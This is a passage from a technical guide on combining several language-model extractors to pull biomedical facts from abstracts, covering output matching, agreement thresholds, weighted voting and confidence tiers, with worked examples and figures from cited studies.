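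A third model should be compared with the chosen pair, because its overlap with A alone doesn't show what it adds to A and C together. In the example, A and C agree on a wrong answer in 12 of the 500 fields, so a third model can expose at most 12 more errors. It may still be useful as a tie-breaker for the 68 disagreements. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) describes an algorithm that chooses models one at a time in this way, based on both their accuracy and the overlap in their errors, and tests it on medical exam questions.

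Adding more models can quickly stop improving accuracy. In *From Small to Large* (2026), twelve models voting on medical questions scored 88.0%, while the best single model scored 88.3% at about a tenth of the cost. The best of all possible four-model groups scored 1.1 points higher than the single model but cost 3.1 times as much.

Even that gain is optimistic, because when many combinations are tried, the top score partly reflects luck. On *BioEVAL* (2026), a set of bioengineering questions, the best five-model vote scored 92.5% and the best single model 90.0%, a difference of about nine questions out of 359. The winning group included a very small model, Qwen-3.5-0.8B, which may have made usefully different errors or may have been a lucky pick. The researchers chose the group using the same questions they scored it on, so they treat the gain as an upper limit. A fairer test would use labelled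 abstracts that were not used to choose the group.

The size of the sample matters less than the number of errors in it. Kohli's estimate of the overlap stabilized after about 200 items, but those models were wrong on roughly three items in ten. An extractor that is wrong on one in ten would need about 600 items to produce as many errors. In the invented table, the difference between B's 30 shared errors and C's 12 is probably real, while the difference between C's 12 and D's 10 could easily be due to chance.

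Rereading the abstract is also worthwhile when several models give the same "wrong" answer, because the label may be mistaken. Bradley looked at seven multiple-choice questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same option that was marked wrong. In six of them, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Romanov and colleagues found several errors in their own reference data this way.

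A table of joint errors goes out of date when the models change. On the troponin task, DeepSeek V4 scored 17.6 points higher than DeepSeek V3.2. Kohli's panel ranged from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Ding's main results come from the GPT-4.1 family. The newest models in Chen's study were from the generation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and Romanov and colleagues' extraction tests used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. All of these predate the leading models of December 2026. Those newer models probably make fewer errors, but they may share a larger proportion of them if the link that Kim and colleagues found between accuracy and error overlap still holds.

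## Matching the models' outputs so that agreement can be counted

Counting how many extractors return a fact requires a rule for deciding when two outputs state the same fact. Extractors often word the same fact differently, so a rule that requires identical text misses much of their agreement, while one that is too loose counts different facts as one.

### One schema for every extractor

Outputs are much easier to match if every extractor fills in the same form. A *schema* describes that form, including the fields or relations to return and the values each one allows. If the schema has a closed list of relation types, such as *causes*, *treats* and *raises level of*, two extractors that find the same link will usually choose the same label. Without a list, one might write "induces" and the other "is responsible for".

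A closed list of labels works badly if the labels overlap. Reichenpfader, Appiagyei and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic induction of common data elements and information extraction*, used a single model to fill in 53 fields for 24,588 abstracts of sarcoma case reports. A model had also drafted the fields and their permitted values, and the treatment field allowed both "Surgery" and "Surgical Excision". If several models were compared, labels like these would cause some equivalent answers to be counted as disagreements.

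Vague labels also cause problems, although the evidence is indirect because it comes from hospital discharge summaries. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, Murin (2026) gave a small and a large version of GPT-5.4 the same prompt and had them choose the main reason for each admission from 47 labels. They chose different labels for nearly half of 1,500 summaries. Catch-all categories such as "other" made up 44% of the small version's labels, compared with 26% of the large version's.

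Zhang and colleagues fixed the entities as well as the relation types in advance when they built MedKGent. A program called PubTator3 marked the entities and gave each one a database identifier, and the language model only chose the relations between them. In a panel that worked this way, every extractor would use the same identifiers and matching would be trivial. But no extractor could recover an entity that the program had missed, and all of them would share the program's mistakes.

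Extractors usually return their answers as JSON, a text format with named fields that software can read. Some systems can block any model output that would break this format.

Requiring a supporting quotation with each fact also helps, because software can check whether the quoted words occur in the abstract. Reichenpfader and colleagues rejected answers that failed this check or used a label outside the list. They rejected only 0.5% of about 1.3 million answers, but 21% of abstracts lost at least one field. In 61% of the rejections, the quotation did not occur in the abstract. An answer can still be wrong when its quotation is genuine, for example if the passage describes a different tumour.

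### Merging three outputs

An invented abstract contains the sentence "Valproic acid (VPA) raised blood levels of lamotrigine and caused acute pancreatitis in two patients." Valproic acid and lamotrigine are epilepsy drugs. Three extractors each return two relations.

| Extractor | Blood levels | Pancreatitis |
|---|---|---|
| A | valproic acid *raises level of* lamotrigine | valproic acid *causes* acute pancreatitis |
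| B | VPA *raises level of* lamotrigine | VPA *treats* acute pancreatitis |
| C | lamotrigine *raises level of* valproic acid | VPA *causes* pancreatitis |

Under exact matching, these are six different candidates with one vote each. A panel that requires two votes would accept none of them, even though all three extractors found both links.

The first step is to normalise the names. *EpiGraph* (2026), which describes a database of epilepsy research, looks for each name in a curated list, then in a list of abbreviations and synonyms that maps "VPA" to "valproate". If both fail, it picks the listed name with the closest meaning, as measured by a language model. Finally, it checks the result against standard medical codes. Extractors should not supply the codes, since Born and colleagues found that models working from memory often returned codes that did not exist.

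Once "VPA" and "valproic acid" are treated as the same drug, A and B agree about the blood levels. The three pancreatitis candidates still differ, partly because C left out "acute". Pancreatitis can also be chronic, so treating names with and without "acute" as equal everywhere would be a mistake. Here the supporting quotations show that A and C took the name from the same words in the abstract, so their two versions can safely be merged under the fuller name.

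The *matching key* is the part of an output that must be identical for two outputs to count as the same candidate. For these relations, the key is the abstract's identifier, the first entity, the relation type and the second entity, in that order. Grouping the outputs by key gives a merged table.

| Candidate | A | B | C | Agreement count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| valproic acid *raises level of* lamotrigine | yes | yes | | 2 |
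| lamotrigine *raises level of* valproic acid | | | yes | 1 |
| valproic acid *causes* acute pancreatitis | yes | | yes | 2 |
| valproic acid *treats* acute pancreatitis | | yes | | 1 |

A threshold of two now accepts both correct facts and rejects both errors. If the key ignored entity order, C's error would count as a third vote for the blood-level relation. For relations without a direction, such as *interacts with*, the entities should go in alphabetical order so that "X interacts with Y" matches "Y interacts with X".

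Counting agreement separately for each part of a fact shows where the extractors disagree. All three found valproic acid and pancreatitis, labelled them as a drug and a disease, and linked them. They disagreed only on the relation type, two to one, so a reviewer only has to choose between *causes* and *treats*. On the blood levels, they disagreed only on the direction. If C had answered that valproic acid was *associated with* pancreatitis, each pancreatitis candidate would have had one vote, but the separate counts would still show that all three extractors had linked the two.

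Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026), in *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, used a key of this kind to merge relations that two models had extracted from PubMed abstracts on rare nerve and muscle diseases. Their schema had 34 relation types and required a quotation for every relation. They also wrote 18 rules to correct common mistakes. One reverses relations in which a disease supposedly causes a gene, and another changes *treated with* to *monitored with* when the "treatment" is a diagnostic test. Rules like these depend on the entity types, so they could not catch C's reversal, in which both entities are drugs. They can also turn a mistake into an extra vote, so the original outputs are worth keeping.

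After merging, 5,456 of the 6,316 relations in the finished database had support from only one model and one source. The count does not show how many of these a second model also found but worded too differently for the key to match.

Two outputs can be counted as agreeing on an entity if they mark the same stretch of text and give it the same type. *Enhancing Biomedical Named Entity Recognition via Multiple Programming Languages Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a system that uses this rule. A single model writes its answer in three programming languages, and the system keeps an entity if at least two of the answers agree on it.

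Numbers need common units, so that "1.5 g" matches "1,500 mg". Asking for the number and the unit separately is easier than splitting them later. Only 1,224 of 2,578 answers about a tumour's largest dimension passed the rules that Reichenpfader and colleagues used to read numbers from them.

The merged table should record which extractor cast each vote as well as the total, because some extractors are more reliable than others and some pairs make the same mistakes. *ChronoMedKG* (Ahmed, Firoozbakht and colleagues, 2026) describes a database of when symptoms appear during a disease, built mostly from abstracts. The published database gives an agreement score for each relation but names only one of the models that returned it. A user who learns that one model is unreliable therefore can't subtract its votes without going back to the raw outputs.

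### Exact wording and the registry study

Young, Fonseca and Poston measured how much apparent disagreement comes from wording alone in *From API to Action*. The evidence is indirect because their four models read ClinicalTrials.gov descriptions of 67 trials, which tested whether weak electric currents applied to the brain help people with Parkinson's disease. All four received the same prompt and JSON schema. One of the researchers, an expert in brain stimulation, annotated every trial from the same text. A second annotated 20 of them and agreed with the first throughout.

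Pairs of models gave identically worded answers 99.3% of the time on whether a trial used brain stimulation and 96.4% on the type of stimulation, but only 48.6% on the part of the brain it targeted. Much of that disagreement came from different names for the same region, such as "M1" and "primary motor cortex". Young and colleagues made a list that mapped every wording to a standard name, and applied it to the models' answers and the expert's.

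| Target of stimulation | Agreement between models | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 33 trials that name a target, exact wording | 48.6% | |
| 33 trials that name a target, synonyms merged | 93.9% | 90.9% |
| All 67 trials, synonyms merged | 97.0% | 95.5% |

The figures for all 67 trials are higher because they include 34 trials that name no target. The percentages imply that the models agreed on essentially all of those 34 and were right.

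Low agreement by exact wording was therefore a poor guide to accuracy. After merging, agreement closely matched accuracy, but this is limited reassurance because most of the wrong answers probably coincided with those of other models. On the 33 trials that name a target, an accuracy of 90.9% means 12 wrong answers out of 132, and agreement of 93.9% means 12 disagreements among 198 pairs of answers. A model that is wrong on its own disagrees with the other three, so 12 such errors would have produced 36 disagreements. Blank answers may explain part of the difference between 36 and 12, because Young and colleagues scored blanks as errors but generally skipped them when comparing models. On another field, whether the stimulation was non-invasive, all four models were wrong about the same trial.

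Using one list of synonyms for both comparisons also carries a risk. If the list wrongly treated two parts of the brain as the same, the models would appear to agree with one another and with the expert even when they named different parts. Young and colleagues published their list, so readers can check it.

### Eight models on five corpora

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Beyond Agreement*, because the models they tested read abstracts and sentences from abstracts. They ran GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and six open-weight models on 500 documents from each of five corpora: BC5CDR, NCBI Disease, BC2GM, JNLPBA and CHEMDNER. For each corpus, every model received the same instructions and list of entity types. The task covered entities but not relations.

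Cao and colleagues merged the 20,000 outputs into 23,700 candidate rows, matching entities by their type and normalised text. Each row also recorded which models had returned the entity and how they had written it. The rows were then compared with the human annotations under four rules for what counted as right. Candidates returned by more models were more often right.

| Rule | What has to match, besides the document and the entity type |
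|---|---|
| Exact span | The wording and the character positions |
| Exact surface | The wording |
| Normalised text | The wording, ignoring capitals, spaces and punctuation |
| Relaxed overlap | Part of the text: one name contains the other, or their positions overlap |

Their main results use the normalised-text rule. Of the 3,866 candidates in a test set, 54.9% counted as right under this rule and 54.8% under the exact-surface rule. Normalisation made little difference because the models mostly copied entities from the text. In the registry study, where the models could describe a target in their own words, merging synonyms changed the result completely.

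The exact-span rule counted only 9.8% of the same candidates as correct. Language models process text in chunks of several characters, so they are bad at counting character positions. A model could extract "misoprostol" correctly and still give the wrong starting position for it.

This is easy to repair, because ordinary software can find the word. Cao and colleagues searched each document for the model's wording, first exactly and then more loosely, and chose the occurrence closest to the position the model had given. GPT-5.5's F1 under the exact-span rule rose from 0.076 to 0.777, and Claude Opus 4.7's from 0.162 to 0.708. MiniMax-M2, an open-weight model, improved from 0.015 to only 0.402, so the repair doesn't make up for a weaker extractor. (CHEMDNER played no part in these comparisons because its public copy lacks reliable positions.)

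A key also has to handle repeated mentions. Cao and colleagues keep a row for each mention, so an abstract that names misoprostol four times gets four rows for it. This suits people annotating the text, but someone building a database usually wants a single row. About one row in six in the four main corpora was a repeat or a variant spelling of an entity already in the table.

Votes were more informative with one row for each entity in a document than with one row for each mention. A correct candidate had more votes than an incorrect one in 84% of comparisons with entity rows and about 75% with mention rows, counting ties as half. One likely reason is that a model that lists a drug once and a model that lists it four times agree about the drug but not about the number of mentions.

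### False agreement from loose matching

IL-2 is a protein that immune cells use to signal to one another, and the IL-2 receptor is the cell-surface protein that detects it. Under the relaxed-overlap rule, an extractor that returns "IL-2" gets credit where the annotators marked "IL-2 receptor", because one name contains the other. If a panel merged its outputs in the same way, it would count one vote for IL-2 and one for its receptor as two votes for the same candidate. Cao and colleagues' key keeps the two apart, but comparing entity types would not, because both are proteins.

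In the four main corpora, switching from the normalised-text rule to relaxed overlap raised the share of candidates counted as right from 59% to 76%. Some of the extra matches have only harmless boundary differences, such as a missing adjective, but others pair different entities. The total does not show how many of each there are.

Matching by spelling has a similar problem. ChronoMedKG merges two relations from different models if the relation type is the same and both pairs of names score at least 80 out of 100 for similarity. The score is twice the number of characters that the names share in the same order, divided by their total length. "Hypertension" and "hypotension" share 10 characters and have 23 in total, so they score 87 and would match, although one means high blood pressure and the other low. "Type 1 diabetes" and "type 2 diabetes" score 93 and would also match. "Valproic acid"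 and its abbreviation "VPA" score only 38 and would not.

Ahmed and colleagues chose 80 after finding that a cut-off of 90 kept synonyms apart and one of 70 merged names for different things. No cut-off can get all three of these examples right, because the pair that should merge has the lowest score. Both relations must also come from the same document, which makes false matches less common, but many abstracts compare type 1 with type 2 diabetes. If one name is similar enough to a second, and the second to a third, all three become one candidate even when the first and third are quite different.

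Even a correct synonym list can merge terms that some tasks need to keep separate. *EpiGraph* maps "Nav1.1", a protein, to "SCN1A", the gene that encodes it. Merging them makes sense in a database of what is involved in epilepsy, but on JNLPBA, where annotators distinguish proteins from DNA, the same mapping would hide errors in entity type.

Reading a sample of the merged pairs is a simple way to find false matches. Reading a sample of the candidates with only one vote can reveal synonyms that the key missed.

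### Failed outputs and missing answers

An extractor sometimes returns nothing usable because the request times out or the output does not fit the schema. Cao and colleagues treated these cases as if the model had found no entities. This is a fair way to score a model, but it makes a technical failure look like a judgement that the text contains no entities. If three of eight extractors fail on an abstract, a threshold of five requires all five remaining extractors to agree.

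Leaving failures out of the total can hide how many models agreed. ChronoMedKG's agreement score is the share of models that returned a relation out of those that processed the document, so 1.0 can mean two out of two or three out of three. It is clearer to record both numbers and to rerun failed requests before counting.

"Not reported" is an answer, unlike a failed request. When an extractor returns it for sample size, it means that the abstract does not give one. If another extractor returns 240, the two disagree and someone should check the abstract. If the other request failed, there is no second answer to compare. Reichenpfader and colleagues therefore stored failures separately from answers of "not mentioned".

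Extractors also have to distinguish "not reported" from "no". If an abstract states that no patient developed pancreatitis, the answer is "no", but if it never mentions pancreatitis, the answer is "not reported". Murin compared three differently worded prompts on 17 yes/no questions about discharge summaries, with "not documented" as a third option. Of the 24,523 disagreements between prompts, 68.6% were between "no" and "not documented", and only 1.9% were between "yes" and "no".

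The two sizes of GPT-5.4 also disagreed on the distinction between "no" and "not documented". With the same prompt, their median agreement was between 0.32 and 0.43, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Murin combined the two answers, it rose to between 0.68 and 0.70. Combining them is reasonable if the only question is whether something happened, but it would be a mistake in a database of side effects, where a trial that looked for pancreatitis and found none is useful evidence. Storing all three answers lets agreement be counted both ways.

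Most abstracts leave most fields unreported, so counting shared blanks as matches can overstate agreement. Reichenpfader and colleagues checked 5,300 answers, and the model's output and the reference were both blank for 4,184 of them. The two matched in 94.9% of the remaining 1,116. Including the blanks would raise the figure to 98.9%, even though the reviewers had not checked whether the model had missed anything in the fields it left blank.

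## Setting the number of models that must agree

Matching the outputs gives each candidate an agreement count, and the threshold is the smallest count at which the panel accepts a candidate. A threshold of one accepts everything the extractors returned. A threshold of two drops candidates that only one extractor returned, and stricter rules require a majority or the whole panel to agree. Raising the threshold usually makes the accepted facts more accurate, but it also leaves more fields blank and omits more facts.

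### Eight small models on trial abstracts

In *Beyond human gold standards*, Courvoisier, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off for single fields. They ran eight open models, all small enough for a consumer graphics card, on 1,020 abstracts of randomised trials in rheumatology. Each model classified the treatment as a drug or something else, and gave the number of patients randomised, or "missing" if the abstract did not report one. Some abstracts give only the size of each treatment group, so the models sometimes had to add up the groups.

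All eight models received the same prompt, with five worked examples and an instruction to give an explanation before the answer. Courvoisier and colleagues then formed all 218 possible panels of three to seven models and tried agreement thresholds from about half the panel to unanimity. If fewer models than the threshold required gave exactly the same answer, the panel gave no answer for that abstract. The researchers had partly revised the human reference standard after comparing it with the models' answers.

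The table gives the median accuracy and coverage for the drug question. The last two columns show these medians as approximate counts per 1,000 abstracts.

| Rule | Accuracy of answers | Coverage | Wrong answers | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 92.9% | 99.8% | 71 | 2 |
| 3 of 4 | 96.2% | 91.8% | 35 | 82 |
| 4 of 5 | 97.8% | 86.6% | 19 | 134 |
| 3 of 3 | 98.2% | 76.1% | 14 | 239 |

When three models choose between two possible answers, at least two must agree unless a model fails to answer. The 2-of-3 rule is therefore a majority vote, and it did no better than a good single model. Qwen 2.5 7B, the best of the eight on this question, scored 93.5% alone.

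Requiring all three models to agree removed about 237 answers per 1,000 abstracts, and about 180 of those were correct. Requiring four of five models to agree was almost as accurate as requiring all three, and it produced answers for a share of abstracts that was 10 percentage points higher, because one model's error no longer blocked an answer.

Panels did better on the number of patients, where wrong answers are less likely to match. The 3-of-4 rule was right 98.7% of the time at 93.5% coverage, and the 4-of-5 rule was right 99.2% of the time at 89.9% coverage.

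These accuracies cover only the abstracts that a panel answered, which tend to be the easier ones. Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model that Courvoisier and colleagues ran for comparison, scored 94.7% on the drug question, or about 947 right answers and 53 wrong ones per 1,000 abstracts. The 4-of-5 rule gives about 847 right and 19 wrong, and leaves 134 unanswered. The panel is the better choice only if someone reads those 134 abstracts or if missing answers do little harm.

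Indirect evidence from other tasks with a fixed set of answers supports the same conclusion. In *AR-Med* (2025), which describes a medical search system, six models all chose the same relevance label for 82.8% of the results tested. Of those labels, 1.16% differed from the human labels, compared with 7.56% overall. But nearly all the unanimous labels were "highly relevant", so the models agreed mostly on the most common answer.

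### Why weak models reduced coverage more than accuracy

The eight models' accuracy ranged from 64.2% for DeepSeek 7B to 93.5% for Qwen on the drug question, and from 72.3% to 96.8% on the number of patients. Yet the choice of models had almost no effect on the accuracy of the answers a panel accepted.

The number of models required to agree had a large effect on coverage. With panels of five, the 4-of-5 rule answered about 90% of abstracts when the panel used the most accurate models and 80% when it used the least accurate. Requiring all five to agree lowered these figures to about 70% and almost 40%.

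Suppose five extractors each answer a yes/no question correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. Under the 4-of-5 rule, they answer 91.9% of abstracts, almost always correctly. If one of them is replaced with an extractor that is right only 64% of the time, coverage falls to 84.4%, because the weak extractor often fails to provide the fourth correct vote. A wrong answer is still accepted only when at least three of the four good extractors are wrong together, so accuracy is still 99.8%.

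A majority vote lacks this protection. Under the 2-of-3 rule, the same replacement leaves coverage at 100% but lowers accuracy from 97.2% to 92.5%, because the weak extractor's answer determines the result whenever the two good ones differ.

The real panels were less accurate than this calculation predicts, which suggests their models shared some errors. Courvoisier and colleagues argue that models trained on different data give different wrong answers, so their mistakes show up as disagreement. This explanation fits the number of patients better than the drug question, which has only two possible answers.

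### Eight models listing entities

Agreement thresholds do much more harm when extractors must list everything of a certain kind. Cao and colleagues scored several agreement rules on their panel of eight models, using the four main corpora and the normalised-text rule for matches.

| Rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the eight models | 0.573 | 0.880 | 0.694 |
| At least 2 | 0.711 | 0.753 | 0.731 |
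| At least 4 | 0.805 | 0.428 | 0.559 |
| At least 6 | 0.878 | 0.263 | 0.405 |
| All 8 | 0.940 | 0.115 | 0.205 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 0.788 | 0.812 | 0.800 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 0.827 | 0.629 | 0.715 |
| GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.763 | 0.854 | 0.806 |

Unanimous candidates were right 94% of the time but included only 11.5% of the annotated mentions. A majority rule, which needs five votes, would fall between the rows for four and six votes, so it would find less than 43% of the mentions.

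Requiring two votes gave lower precision and recall than GPT-5.5 alone, and requiring four was worse than Claude alone on both measures. Of the thresholds in the table, only six and eight gave higher precision than the best single model. Accepting anything that either of the two strongest models returned gave the best F1, but it was only 0.006 higher than that of GPT-5.5 alone. Adding the other six models to this pair raised recall by 2.6 points but cut precision from 0.763 to 0.573.

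Accuracy still rose with the number of votes. Candidates with exactly one vote were right 26.6% of the time. The totals behind the table imply about 62% for two or three votes, 71% for four or five, and 83% for six or seven. These figures are more useful for setting a threshold than the combined precision of all candidates at or above it. For example, raising the threshold from two votes to four discards candidates that are right about 62% of the time.

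### Why lists lose more than fields

An extractor that fills in a field has to give an answer for every abstract. When Courvoisier and colleagues' eight models extracted the number of patients, their accuracies added up to 7.1, so the right answer received about seven of the eight votes on average. When models are this accurate, a threshold of four agreeing models out of five is easy to reach.

A model that lists entities can miss any of them. The eight models in Cao and colleagues' panel had recalls from 0.283 to 0.812, and six of them found fewer than half of the annotated mentions. The recalls add up to 3.5, so an annotated mention received about 3.5 of eight votes on average. A threshold of four therefore rejects many annotated mentions, and requiring all eight models to agree can never recover more mentions than the model with the lowest recall finds.

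The loss would be even larger if the models missed mentions independently, because all eight would find the same mention less than 0.1% of the time, instead of 11.5%. The models tend to find the same easy mentions, so a strict threshold mainly keeps facts that one good extractor would have found anyway.

Part of the loss comes from counting every mention separately, so someone building a database of drugs would lose less than the table suggests.

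Indirect evidence suggests that the vocabulary matters too. In *Application of large language models to the annotation of cell lines*, which used records of genomics datasets, pairs of models gave identical answers for 80–90% of records when naming mouse strains, but for only 55–67% when naming cell lines. Requiring three models to match on cell lines raised precision and lowered coverage.

### Thresholds for relations

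Relations are harder still to match, because both entities and the link between them must match. If two extractors agree on each of these three parts 90% of the time, independently, they agree on the whole relation only 73% of the time. *Retrieval-Augmented Multi-Prompt Ensemble for Minor-Grain Breeding Information Extraction* (2026), on crop-breeding texts, counts a vote only if the entities' types and positions match as well.

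BioRED, a corpus of 600 PubMed abstracts with annotated relations, and ChemProt, which covers relations between chemicals and proteins, would be good corpora for measuring how precision changes with the number of models that agree. No published study appears to have done this with a panel of prompted language models. Brokman, Ai and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for end-to-end zero-shot biomedical relation extraction*, evaluated three OpenAI models on seven relation corpora. The top three teams in a competition on BioRED combined models, but according to *Biomedical retrieval-augmented generation for relation classification*, their systems were built around smaller models with biomedical training.

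The closest evidence comes from Xie, Fang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs build inconsistent knowledge graphs from one immune-checkpoint corpus*. They gave four models the same prompt and 9,978 abstracts about immune checkpoints, which are proteins that restrain immune responses and are blocked by several cancer drugs. They then checked whether two existing databases, STRING and KEGG, supported the extracted relations between genes.

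| Models that returned the relation | Relations kept | Supported by a database |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 95,981 | |
| At least 2 | 14,404 | 35.8% |
| At least 3 | 4,274 | 36.9% |
| All 4 | 1,086 | 42.3% |

Requiring at least two models to agree removed 85% of the relations, and requiring all four to agree removed 99%. Relations from DeepSeek-V3, the best single model, had a support rate of 37.7%. Thresholds of two and three models did slightly worse than DeepSeek-V3 alone. Unanimous relations did better, but the difference could be due to chance.

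Database support is a poor measure of precision, since a correct new finding may not be in any database. Two experts read a sample of 151 relations from all four models, and both accepted 138 (91%). Most relations with a single vote were therefore probably right, and the models differed mainly in which facts they returned. Different wordings probably explain some of the remaining disagreement, because Xie and colleagues merged synonyms for only some kinds of entity. They also counted votes across the whole collection, so two models could agree on a relation they had found in different abstracts. Requiring both to find it in the same abstract would leave even fewer relations with agreement.

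Builders of medical databases often require two votes without measuring what other thresholds would do. *Clinical Knowledge Graph Construction and Evaluation with Multi-LLMs via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which provides indirect evidence from clinical text, accepts a fact when two of three models validate it, but had no human annotations to test this rule against. For ChronoMedKG, two or three models read each document, and Ahmed and colleagues kept a relation only if at least two of them agreed on it. This reduced 13 million extracted relations to 460,497, or 3.5%. That figure somewhat exaggerates the loss, because each remaining relation replaces at least two extractions. The paper doesn't report accuracy at different thresholds, so it can't show whether two was a good choice.

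One way to lose fewer relations is to ask every extractor about each pair of entities in turn. This makes the task more like filling in a field, because an extractor has to answer "no relation" instead of leaving the pair out. When Mraz and colleagues tried this with single models, it produced more false links. They did not test whether an agreement threshold would remove the extra ones.

### Giving better models more weight

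Counting votes equally gives GPT-5.5 the same influence as a model that finds a third as many entities. *Weighted voting* gives more reliable models more influence. For a yes/no question, the best weight for a model with accuracy p is log(p / (1 − p)), provided that both answers are equally common, the models' errors are independent, and each model is equally likely to be wrong whether the correct answer is yes or no.

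On Courvoisier and colleagues' drug question, Qwen 2.5 7B would get a weight of 2.7, Granite 3.0 8B 1.6 and DeepSeek 7B 0.6. If Qwen output "drug" and the other two output "not a drug", the weighted vote would be "drug", by 2.7 to 2.2.

With three extractors of similar accuracy, weighting their votes does not change the result, because any two still outweigh the third. *RoBiologyDataChoiceQA* (2025) used a plain majority for this reason. It studied Romanian biology questions, so it is only indirect evidence about extraction. On questions with one right answer, a vote among its three strongest models scored 71.9%, lower than the 73.3% the best of them scored alone.

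Cao and colleagues tested a weighted vote, using labelled candidates to learn a weight for each of their eight models. It ranked a right candidate above a wrong one in 86% of comparisons, compared with 75% for the plain count. The gain nearly disappeared when they chose a cut-off to reach 95% precision. The weighted vote then accepted 341 of 3,866 candidates and the plain count 293, so recall rose only from 11.6% to 13.4%. When they repeated the test with ten different divisions of the documents, the weighted vote accepted fewer candidates on average than the plain count. Weighting the models improved the overall ranking but did not reliably increase the number of candidates that could be accepted at high precision.

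### Estimating error rates without labels

Learning the weights normally requires labelled abstracts, but Dawid and Skene's 1979 method estimates them from the votes alone. It starts with a provisional answer for each item, such as the majority answer, and counts how often each extractor differs from it. It then uses those error rates to recalculate the probability of each answer, and repeats the two steps until the estimates converge.

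The method estimates a separate error rate for each type of mistake. Suppose three extractors label drug-disease pairs by whether the drug causes the disease, and 20% of the pairs are truly causal. Extractor A labels 95% of the causal pairs as causal, but also half of the others. B and C each label 80% of the causal pairs and 5% of the others as causal. If the errors are independent, a pair labeled causal by B and C but not A has a 0.86 probability of being causal. The probability is 0.62 for a pair labeled causal by A and B but not C, although both pairs have two causal labels.

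*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a guide for management researchers, recommends the method when models often disagree or when some have consistent biases. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used it to combine two models' labels for code comments, starting from 400 human annotations. Those annotations mattered because when only two models vote and they disagree, you can't tell from their votes which one is wrong. Both sources are from outside biomedicine.

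The method's weakness is its assumption that the extractors err independently once the true answer is fixed. Suppose two extractors are each right on 80% of yes/no items and always give the same answer, while a third is right on 90% and errs independently. The method treats the answers of the two identical extractors as the truth and estimates their accuracy at 100%. The third agrees with them on 74% of items, so its estimated accuracy is 74%, which makes the best of the three extractors appear to be the worst.

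*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) constructs a case in which assuming that models err independently leads to the wrong answer, even when every model's true error rates are known. Gorbett and colleagues used Dawid–Skene estimates to set an upper bound on how often two models would both accept a false claim. The rate they measured with labels could exceed that bound because the method had counted some shared errors as evidence that the claims were true.

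*Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) gives related models less weight, so that a group built on the same base model counts as about one vote. This would correct the example with two identical extractors, but it helps less with the many errors that models from different makers share. A labelled sample is still a more dependable way to learn how much to trust each combination of votes.

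### Choosing a threshold from the costs

Suppose a false fact costs f, a missed fact costs m, and a candidate is right with probability p. Accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − p)f, and rejecting it has an expected cost of pm. Accepting is therefore cheaper when

p > f / (f + m)

If accepting a false fact is as bad as missing a true one, the panel should accept any candidate that is more likely right than wrong. In Cao and colleagues' data, that means a threshold of two models. If accepting a false fact is ten times as bad, the probability that a candidate is right, p, has to exceed 0.91, and only candidates that all the models agree on qualify.

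This calculation finds the best threshold for the plain count, but another rule may have a lower total penalty. The next table uses the precision and recall figures from the same study. It gives the number of false and missed facts per 100 annotated mentions, and the total penalty when a missed fact counts as 1 and a false fact counts as 0.2, 1 or 10. The penalties were calculated before rounding.

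| Rule | False | Missed | Cost if f = 0.2 | Cost if f = 1 | Cost if f = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the eight models | 65.6 | 12.0 | 25 | 78 | 668 |
| At least 2 | 30.6 | 24.7 | 31 | 55 | 331 |
| At least 4 | 10.4 | 57.2 | 59 | 68 | 161 |
| At least 6 | 3.7 | 73.7 | 74 | 77 | 110 |
| All 8 | 0.7 | 88.5 | 89 | 89 | 96 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 21.8 | 18.8 | 23 | 41 | 237 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 13.2 | 37.1 | 40 | 50 | 169 |
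| GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.5 | 14.6 | 20 | 41 | 280 |

Someone building a search tool might set f at 0.2, counting a false result one-fifth as much as a missed one, because users can ignore false results but never see missed ones. Accepting anything that either of the two strongest models extracts then gives the lowest weighted error total. When both errors count equally (f = 1), GPT-5.5 alone and the pair are practically tied, and both do better than every threshold on the full panel. At f = 3, Claude alone has the lowest total, 77.

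The stricter thresholds give the lowest total penalty only once a false fact counts about four times as much as a missed one. When it counts ten times as much (f = 10), requiring unanimity is best, but its penalty of 96 is barely below the 100 for extracting nothing. The stricter thresholds would probably matter more with a panel of eight equally strong models.

The calculation changes if people check the abstracts the panel leaves unanswered, because a blank then adds reading time instead of losing a fact. On Courvoisier and colleagues' drug question, moving from 2 of 3 to 3 of 4 prevents 36 wrong answers per 1,000 abstracts and adds 80 abstracts to check, or about two checks per error prevented. Moving from 3 of 4 to 4 of 5 takes just over three checks per error prevented, and moving from 4 of 5 to 3 of 3 takes about 20. If correcting a wrong answer later takes as long as ten checks, and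 the checks are reliable, 4 of 5 is the best of these four rules.

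## Turning agreement into confidence tiers

A single threshold divides candidates into accepted and rejected. Many projects also need a middle group for candidates that are probably right but worth a quick check. A *confidence tier* is a group of candidates that are treated the same way because their measured accuracy is similar.

Someone has to check a sample to find that accuracy, because the agreement count alone does not give it. Candidates with four votes out of five might be right 60% or 99% of the time, not necessarily 80%, depending on the task and on how many errors the extractors share.

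Confidence labels fixed in advance can mislead. *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that extracted results such as median survival from the publications of 30 cancer trials. The system reread the source over three rounds to correct itself, and labelled each result high, medium or low confidence according to how consistent the result stayed between rounds. Of the high-confidence results, 670 of 741 (90%) were right, compared with 12 of 29 (41%) for medium and 8 of 34 (24%) for low, so a "medium" result was more likely wrong than right. This evidence is indirect because the models read full publications.

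### Measuring accuracy at each agreement count

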